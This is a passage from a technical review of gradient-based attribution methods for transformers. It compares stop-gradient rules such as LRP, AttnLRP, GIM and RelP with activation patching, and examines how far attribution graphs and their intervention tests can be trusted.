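Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proposed both stop-gradients for this reason. They worked within layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that divide the output score among the inputs one layer at a time and keep the total constant. They showed that gradient × input breaks this requirement in attention heads and in LayerNorm. In LayerNorm, the fraction of the total that survives is

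$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}}{\epsilon + \text{Var}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, only 0.001% survives. After Ali and colleagues treated patterns and scales as constants, the contributions added up to nearly the output score.

They then tested whether the contributions identify the inputs that matter. For text, they started from a sequence of "unknown" tokens, restored the real tokens from most to least relevant, and recorded the probability of the correct class as they went. A higher average probability means the method ranked the important tokens first. The table shows their results averaged over nine datasets of text, images and molecules.

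| Treated as constant | Average score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.728 |
| attention patterns | 0.737 |
| normalisation scales | 0.777 |
| both | 0.783 |

Most of the gain came from freezing the LayerNorm scales. Freezing them alone improved the score on all nine datasets, while freezing only the attention patterns slightly lowered it on two.

Contributions can add up to the right total without being individually correct. Ali and colleagues note that their attention rule gives the queries a contribution of exactly zero. The early head in the induction example would also get no credit. The total is still right because the rule assigns everything to the values.

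### Reopening the attention route

Achtibat and colleagues (2024) objected to this omission and proposed AttnLRP, which sends part of the contribution through the attention pattern. When two quantities are multiplied, such as attention weights and values, it gives half of the contribution to each, then passes the pattern's half back through the softmax. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that this softmax rule is the same as gradient × input with the ordinary softmax derivative.

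For the example head with an output of 1.6, AttnLRP assigns 0.8 to the values and 0.11 each to the queries and keys. The remaining 0.58 belongs to the constant term in the linear approximation of the softmax, so it isn't assigned to any input. Because the rule uses the ordinary derivative, it also assigns almost nothing to a score when the softmax can compensate for its loss.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on the language model BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. It judges them by their agreement with leave-one-out, which removes one input token, reruns the model and records the change in output. Ali and colleagues' rule agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did, although AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete tokens. Freezing the attention patterns helped most in the middle and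 late layers, while AttnLRP's rule for products could be better in the early ones.

They also found that when a product's attribution is split equally between its two factors, the results depend partly on the order in which the code multiplies. Suppose the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, and the output is their product, 24. The inputs get attributions of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. In either case, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24.

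Kramár and colleagues (2024) instead still aimed to approximate activation patching, and corrected two failures of the gradient. Their method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax when it estimates the effect of a new query or key. This matters when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position. Suppose a head gives one of two positions a weight of 0.998, and a new key lowers that position's score by 12. The weight falls by 0.995, but the gradient gives an estimated fall of only 0.03 because the softmax is almost flat there.

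The other failure occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects cancel, so its total gradient is close to zero. AtP* breaks the cancellation by repeating the estimate with the gradient removed in some layers. It uses the stop-gradient to find hidden effects, whereas Ali and colleagues used it to decide which routes to count.

### GIM on a circuit benchmark

Edin and colleagues combined several of these ideas in Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which changes the backward pass in three ways:

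- It treats every normalisation scale as a constant.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, as AttnLRP does.
- It calculates the softmax derivative from a flatter attention pattern (a temperature of 2), so that the gradient doesn't vanish when several positions hold similar values.

The halving corrects for double counting. If an input of 3 gives a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but gradient × input predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the full effect once through the query and again through the key. Edin and colleagues accept that halving is crude for a component that affects only the query or only the key.

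GIM was tested on the circuit localisation track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each method ranks the edges of a model by importance. The benchmark keeps a share of the top edges as the circuit, replaces the activations on the other edges with those from another prompt, and measures how much of the model's logit difference the circuit recovers. The score averages this recovery over circuit sizes, from very small circuits to the full model.

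| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GIM | 2.13 |
| edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (best version) | 1.56 |
| edge attribution patching | 0.93 |
| random ranking | 0.27 |

Integrated gradients average the gradient over several points between the two inputs, which takes more computation. GIM needs only one backward pass.

A score of 1 would mean that the circuits matched the full model on average, so GIM's circuits had a far larger logit difference than the full model. This happens when a method leaves out components that lower the logit difference, such as the negative name movers. The benchmark's second measure penalises any departure from the full model's performance and ignores the sign of the importance scores. Lower is better on this measure, and GIM tied with the best integrated-gradients method at 0.07, while edge attribution patching scored 0.08. GIM's advantage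 therefore seems to be mainly in telling helpful edges from harmful ones. Edin and colleagues consider the second measure flawed because it penalises a method for correctly finding harmful components.

### What the scale freeze adds

Edin and colleagues removed the changes one at a time to find out which mattered. They ran this test on input tokens instead of edges because it takes less compute. To measure comprehensiveness, they removed tokens from most to least important and recorded how far the output fell. They also measured sufficiency by removing the least important tokens first, which should change the output little if the ranking is good.

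Across five models and six datasets, removing the scale freeze from GIM lowered comprehensiveness in 22 of 30 cases. For Llama-3.2 1B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, it fell from 0.69 to 0.36. The main exception was Qwen-2.5 3B:

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, full GIM | Without the scale freeze |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| FEVER | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| HateXplain | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Movie reviews | 0.76 | 0.88 |
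| SciFact | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Twitter | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Without the freeze, comprehensiveness for this model rose on five of the six datasets, but sufficiency worsened on five. GIM became better at finding the tokens that matter most but worse at finding those that matter least. Comprehensiveness also rose for Qwen-2.5 1.5B on FEVER, from 0.51 to 0.54.

The freeze was much less reliable by itself. When Edin and colleagues added it to the ordinary gradient, comprehensiveness rose in 16 cases and fell in 13. For Qwen-2.5 3B on HateXplain, it fell from 0.53 to 0.18. The freeze therefore helps mostly when combined with the other changes, especially the halving. Removing the halving often hurt results the most, while removing the softmax change usually made little difference.

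This result is less favourable to the freeze than those of Ali and colleagues, who found a gain on every dataset. Both studies add or remove many tokens in order, so that doesn't explain the difference. However, Edin and colleagues used larger, instruction-tuned language models.

### RelP and single replacements

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) evaluates relevance patching (RelP) directly against activation patching. RelP uses the attribution patching formula but computes the gradient with the normalisation scale and part of the MLP activation function held constant. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1, and RelP treats this factor as a constant. In models with gated MLPs, RelP also halves the gradient at the multiplication. It does not freeze the attention patterns.

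The researchers used 100 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names swapped. They replaced one activation at a time, recomputed everything downstream, and correlated the measured effects with each estimate. These are the correlations for four of their eight models, with the ordinary gradient first and RelP second.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
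| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. It was clearly weaker on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, but still better than the ordinary gradient.

It may seem odd that freezing a scale improves the estimate of an effect in which the scale is free to change. The reason is that a derivative describes only very small changes. Suppose a patch replaces the stream (4, 4) with (−4, 4), which has the same length. In the two-dimensional example, the logit goes from 1 to −1. The frozen derivative predicts this change of −2 exactly, but the full derivative predicts only −1. In general, if the replacement has the same length as the original stream $r$ and differs from it by $\Delta$,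 the full derivative misses the change in the logit by

$$\text{logit} \times \frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}{2\,\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

This follows from the earlier formula for the gap between the two derivatives, because $2\, r \cdot \Delta = -\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$ when the patch doesn't change the stream's length. If a head's change is a tenth as long as the stream, the error is 0.5% of the logit, but it is large when the patch replaces the whole stream. This fits Nanda's observation that attribution patching works well for head outputs and badly for the residual stream, even near the last layer. Nanda suggested treating the LayerNorm scale as a constant, but only if the model doesn't use LayerNorm for meaningful computation.

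The activation rule also suits large changes. For an input of −1, GELU gives −0.16, so setting the input to zero raises the output by 0.16. The ordinary derivative at −1 is about −0.08, which predicts a fall of 0.08. RelP's constant factor is 0.16, which predicts the rise exactly.

### Why removing LayerNorm didn't help

Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 small and found no improvement in attribution patching. If freezing the scale improves the estimates, removing the variable scale should have improved them too.

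One possible explanation is that the methods estimate different quantities. A single-replacement test changes one component and reruns the model, while a joint-removal test changes many at once. When one component can stand in for another, the two tests give different results, so a gradient method can't match both.

| Work | Constant in the backward pass | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | scales, patterns or both | restoring or removing many tokens |
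| You and colleagues | patterns | removing one token |
| Edin and colleagues | scales, with two further changes | removing many tokens or edges |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | scales and activation factors | replacing one activation |
| Baroni and colleagues | nothing (no LayerNorm in the model) | replacing one residual stream vector |

The target probably explains part of the disagreement over attention, where frozen patterns do better against leave-one-out and AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion tests. It may also explain why GIM does well on the circuit benchmark, but it can't explain the LayerNorm results by itself. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used single replacements on IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, and their correlation for the residual stream rose from 0.753 to 0.968.

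A more likely explanation is that RelP also changes how the MLPs are treated. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues never tested the scale rule alone, so the improvement could come largely from the activation rule. This would fit Baroni and colleagues' conclusion that the remaining errors come from other nonlinear operations, and the uneven results Edin and colleagues got when they added only the scale freeze.

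A stop-gradient changes the estimate but not the measured effect, while removing LayerNorm changes both, because the retrained model may rely more on other nonlinear steps. The fine-tuned control accounts for the effect of fine-tuning alone, but not for this possible shift toward other nonlinear steps.

The two studies measured accuracy differently. Baroni and colleagues summed the absolute errors of the estimates, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used a correlation, which would be perfect even if every estimate were twice the true effect. A method can therefore improve on one measure without improving on the other.

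The results are compatible, but they don't show how much the scale freeze contributes. One could settle most of this question by applying only RelP's scale rule to the original GPT-2 small, then only its activation rule, and reporting both correlations and absolute errors.

### Benchmark scores and real routes

The circuit benchmark also includes edge activation patching, which exactly measures the effect of replacing each edge. This method scored slightly higher than GIM on IOI in GPT-2 small (2.30 to 2.24), but in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, GIM scored higher on both IOI (2.02 to 1.21) and multiple-choice questions (2.47 to 0.85). If the score depended only on how accurately a method estimates the effects of single replacements, no gradient method should beat exact measurement. A high score therefore shows that a method's top edges work well together as a circuit, not that the method estimated each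 edge's effect correctly.

A good score also doesn't show that a frozen route is unimportant. RelP's estimates correlated closely with effects measured while the scale was free to respond, which supports them as approximations but doesn't show that the scale had no role. Any method that freezes the final scale attributes almost no effect to entropy neurons, and this omission might barely change the score on a benchmark based on the logit difference for a few tasks. To test whether a route matters, a researcher has to freeze it in the forward pass and measure what changes, as Stolfo and colleagues did for entropy neurons.

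*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses RelP to trace circuits of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but also stops the gradient through queries and keys. RelP's correlations with activation patching came from a version that let the gradient through both, so they don't show how accurate the estimates are when attention is also frozen.

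## Attribution graphs tested by intervention

An attribution graph uses stop-gradients to describe how the parts of a model influence one another and the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They then changed parts of the models to test whether the graphs predicted the results. Such a test can only check computations that it leaves free to respond to the change, and many of the tests freeze the same things as the graph.

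### The local replacement model

Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues use learned features as the nodes of the graph. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs from a small number of active features. A feature in layer $\ell'$ reads the residual stream there and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

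$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active at a typical token.

The reconstruction $\hat{y}$ had a normalised error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with features and ran it normally, errors built up from layer to layer, and the top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts.

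They therefore build a separate local replacement model for each prompt, which differs from the original in three ways:

- Features replace the MLPs.
- At every layer and position, a constant error term makes up the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction.
- Attention patterns and normalisation denominators keep the values they had on this prompt.

On that prompt, the local replacement model reproduces all of the original model's activations and logits exactly. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away. One cause of divergence is that the error terms stay constant when a feature changes, whereas the part of the MLP they represent might respond.

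### What an edge measures

With the attention patterns and denominators frozen, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold in each feature. The influence of a feature $s$ on the input of a later feature $t$ is then linear, and the weight of the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},\,t}^{\ell_t}$$

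Here $a_s$ is the source feature's activation, and $J$ is the derivative of the residual stream at the target feature's layer and position with respect to the residual stream at the source's. The derivative is taken with stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators, so it includes paths along the residual stream and through the heads' value and output matrices, but none through other features. Apart from constant biases, the edges into a feature sum to its preactivation, its value before the threshold.

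An edge is an exact direct effect in the local replacement model, but it may be wrong for the original model. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and reaches its target through one head. The head gives the feature's position a weight of 0.5, its matrices turn each unit of the feature into 3 units of input to the target, and the LayerNorm scale is 4. The edge is 2 × 3 × 0.5/4 = 0.75, so doubling the feature adds 0.75 to the target in the local replacement model. In the original model, the stronger feature might also raise the attention weight to 0.8 and the scale to 5. The target would then receive 4 × 3 × 0.8/5 = 1.92, an increase of 1.17.

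To estimate effects that pass through several features, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale those entering each node so that they sum to one. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where each power of $A$ adds the paths that are one step longer. Influence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether one feature strengthens or weakens another.

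### Clamped and iterative interventions

To test a graph, the researchers change a feature in the original model. This is complicated because a cross-layer feature writes to several layers. In the original model, what it writes to layer 3 may partly result from what it writes to layer 2, so adding a change at both layers could count the same effect twice.

Their main method, constrained patching, avoids this by clamping the MLP outputs in a range of layers. The researchers first compute what those outputs would be if only the chosen feature changed, then hold them at those values and let the MLPs after the range respond. If they change a feature in layer 1 and clamp layers 1 to 5, a feature in layer 3 may receive a different input, but this can't alter the MLP outputs in layers 3 to 5.

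Iterative patching recomputes the features inside the range layer by layer, so a change in one feature can activate or suppress features in later layers. This captures more of the effect, but repeatedly encoding and decoding features lets the transcoder's errors accumulate. Ameisen and colleagues also froze the attention patterns at their values from the unmodified run.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Haiku, the graph contained separate routes for the sum's approximate size and its last digit. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98, as if both numbers ended in 9, while the features for approximate size hardly changed. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92. The model did use both routes, but the graph could not be used to predict its exact answer.

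Two choices make these tests easier to pass. For many interventions, the researchers tried different ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect on the output. They also often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, because setting them to zero did not change the prediction much. In a test on acronyms, reversing one feature had only a minor effect on the logit, but multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. Such tests can show that a connection exists and has the right sign, but they provide little evidence about whether its weight is correct.

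### How well the predictions match

To compare predicted and measured effects numerically, Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, clamping the feature's own layer and the two after it, and recorded how much later features changed. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and the size of the change was 0.72. Influence also predicted the effect on the output distribution better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the logits did.

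A second test made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, with attention patterns frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes in their activations. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, the error is at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 whatever the vector's length, so most of it probably came from the mismatch in direction.

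Over the following layers, the changes in the original and replacement models gradually agreed less in direction, and their sizes became very different, particularly with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen denominators cause the difference in size, since the original model divides a longer residual stream vector by a larger scale and the replacement model doesn't. Freezing the denominators in the original model as well would test this explanation.

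The graphs are therefore more reliable for a feature's effects on the next few layers than for its effect on the output many layers later. The figures probably also overstate how accurate the graphs are for an unconstrained model, because the original model couldn't change its attention patterns in response to the interventions.

Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* provides some outside confirmation of the method. It applied the method to the greater-than task and found interesting structure with little manual guidance. The results also suggest that sparse models may divide up a mechanism in different ways.

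### Why direct edges nearly always pass

If a researcher freezes the attention patterns and clamps the layers between two features, the source feature can affect the target only through fixed linear weights, the same weights used to calculate the edge between them in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that confirmation is guaranteed when the clamped range ends at the target's layer.

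Suppose that in a graph, feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises a token's logit. Suppressing A under these conditions will lower B almost automatically. The test becomes informative at the next step, where the original MLPs have to turn the change in B into a change in C and then in the logit. If C doesn't fall, the transcoder may have learned a connection that the model doesn't use, or another part of the model may have compensated.

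### Settings in the circuit-tracer library

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, present an open-source library that computes these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters and runs interventions on them. It offers three kinds of intervention:

| Setting | What stays fixed | What can respond |
|---|---|---|
| iterative patching (the default) | the values of the chosen features | all later features |
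| constrained patching | MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers | MLPs after the range |
| direct-effects patching | everything the graph freezes, as the name implies | only what the direct edges reach |

These settings differ mainly in how they treat the MLPs. Freezing attention patterns is a separate choice, which the paper doesn't discuss for interventions, so a researcher who uses the library should report both the MLP setting and whether attention was frozen. The default also differs from the main method of Ameisen and colleagues, so the same change to a feature can give a different result.

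The library's first case study uses constrained patching. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma-2 2B normally answers "Austin", and its graph includes features for Texas. The researchers multiplied these features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their usual value, clamping layers 16 to 21. The top answer changed from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%. This supports the claim that the model identifies the state before its capital. But Gemma-2 2B has 26 layers, numbered from 0, so only the last four MLPs could change in response, and the features were set far outside their normal range.

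### What the graph leaves out

Freezing the attention patterns causes the failure that Ameisen and colleagues discuss at most length. They asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered B. The graph traced this answer to features that respond to text following "(b)", and to the letter itself. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that computation determined where the model attended, and the graph treats attention patterns as fixed.

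They found many prompts on which this makes the graphs "essentially useless". An intervention with frozen attention patterns can't reveal the problem, because it also excludes effects that pass through changes in those patterns. The graph and the test can therefore agree closely even if both leave out the most important step.

Freezing attention patterns also limits what researchers can conclude from the shape of a graph. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared graphs of Llama 3 8B answering questions from retrieved documents, using 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three datasets. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths and drew on the evidence more evenly. Because attention patterns are fixed, the graphs can show what the model did with a misleading passage but not why it attended to that passage.

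### Explaining attention scores with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing step. Before the softmax, a head's score depends linearly on the stream at the query position and linearly on the stream at the key position. If we write each stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

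$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\; u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

Features at the query position have activations $a_i$ and directions $u_i$, and those at the key position have activations $b_j$ and directions $v_j$. The formula leaves out constant factors and treats the normalisation as linear.

Suppose a "correct answer" feature has an activation of 3 at the key position, while the query position has a "multiple-choice question" feature with an activation of 2 and a constant bias of 1. If $W_{QK}$ gives a weight of 0.5 to the pair of features and 0.2 to the pair formed by the bias and the "correct answer" feature, they add 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 and 1 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the attention score. The head would attend somewhat to correct answers in any context, and much more in a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues found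 a similar pattern in the heads that Haiku uses for the question about World War II.

They also need to know which heads carry each edge. This is difficult with transcoder features several layers apart, because the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the residual stream at each layer as a sum of features. Edges then run only between neighbouring layers, and the part that head $h$ carries is

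$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\big) \cdot A_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $O_h$ and $V_h$ are the head's output and value matrices and $A_h(p_s, p_t)$ is its attention weight between the two positions. The disadvantage is that influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, so those edges may hold only for changes close to the original prompt.

Which head carries an edge can be the crucial information. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, broadly similar features at "banana" led to the answer, but different heads carried the edges. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and others do so when it doesn't. The researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of both groups. Attention to "banana" then shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed to "No".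 A graph that sums the contributions of all heads would obscure this difference.

In another test, Haiku completed the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The heads that copy "Sally" attend to tokens with a feature for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues reduced this feature in the keys of between 3% and 10% of all heads, without changing the values, and the model predicted generic names for aunts. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. They attribute the difference to later heads that start attending to "Sally" when the earlier ones stop.

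The method explains attention scores, but the softmax makes the attention each position receives depend on the scores at other positions too. Among ten positions, one with a score of 3.6 receives about 80% of the attention if the other nine score zero, but only about 0.2% if one of them scores 10. Kamath and colleagues can list the feature pairs at every position, but finding which other positions matter still takes manual work. Error terms can also end the trace early. In the multiple-choice example, they prevented the researchers from tracing how the model computes the "correct answer" features.

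Other researchers are also studying how attention patterns form, which attribution graphs don't explain when they hold those patterns fixed. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts, without listing every pair of features. Neuronpedia, an online interpretability platform, can generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that have separate nodes for attention and list the feature pairs that determine where each node attends.

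### The same method in an image generator

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) apply the method to FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that turns random noise into an image in four denoising steps. In its early blocks, text and image have separate residual streams and separate MLPs, and they exchange information only through joint attention.

The local replacement model freezes individual parts of an operation where possible. LayerNorm recomputes the mean it subtracts but keeps its recorded denominator. Attention keeps its recorded weights but applies the value and output matrices to the current stream. A feature in the text stream can therefore influence one in the image stream through the values, but it can't change where the image positions attend.

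FLUX also scales and shifts each normalised vector, and scales each layer's output, by amounts that depend on the denoising step and a summary of the prompt. Mazur and colleagues record these amounts and treat them as constants. This is a weaker assumption than freezing attention or a normalisation denominator, because the amounts don't depend on the residual stream, so changing a feature wouldn't alter them in the original model either.

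Mazur and colleagues let much more of the model respond in their interventions than in their graphs. They scale a feature at every position and, in most cases, at every denoising step. The transcoder replaces the MLP that contains the feature, but everything else runs normally, including 41 later blocks that the graphs don't cover. They judge the effect by looking at the finished image. For ten experiments, people labelled pairs of images without knowing which one came from the intervention.

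One experiment tried to correct the model's bias towards certain colours. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen because they were active together with the target. This is good evidence that the graph helps to find useful features, because the comparison doesn't favour the graph's own assumptions. It doesn't show that the edge weights are accurate, since many routes could lead from a feature to the finished image. In an exploratory search, Mazur and colleagues built about 150 graphs and followed up those that suggested a testable hypothesis, so the successes don't show how often a typical graph would be right.

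### Agreement under clamping and in a free run

How much a match between graph and experiment supports depends on what the experiment recomputes.

| What the experiment recomputes | What a match supports |
|---|---|
| nothing between the two features | the calculation of the edge |
| MLPs after a clamped range | the later steps in the graph, given where the heads attended |
| features inside the range as well | the same for steps inside the range, if the transcoder is accurate |
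| everything | the predicted effect of the intervention on the model |

Only a free run can show whether an effect survives changes in attention, normalisation and the parts of the MLPs that the features don't capture. Researchers who want to use a feature to control a model's behaviour need to know this. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, a frozen test would wrongly suggest that changing less than half the necessary heads is enough.

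An attribution graph isn't necessarily wrong if its prediction differs from the result of a free run, where nothing is frozen. If suppressing a feature lowers a logit by 2.0 with attention patterns frozen but by only 0.5 in a free run, the graph may correctly describe the effect through the frozen patterns while other heads compensate. If the logit instead falls by 0.1 with patterns frozen and by 2.0 in a free run, most of the effect depends on changes in attention that the graph leaves out.

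Even if an intervention in a free run has the effect the graph predicts, this doesn't confirm the route. If the graph shows a chain from A through B and C to the logit, suppressing A might lower the logit through attention instead of through B. The researcher can check by suppressing A again while holding B at its normal value and letting everything else run. If the logit falls just as far, the effect doesn't depend on the change in B.
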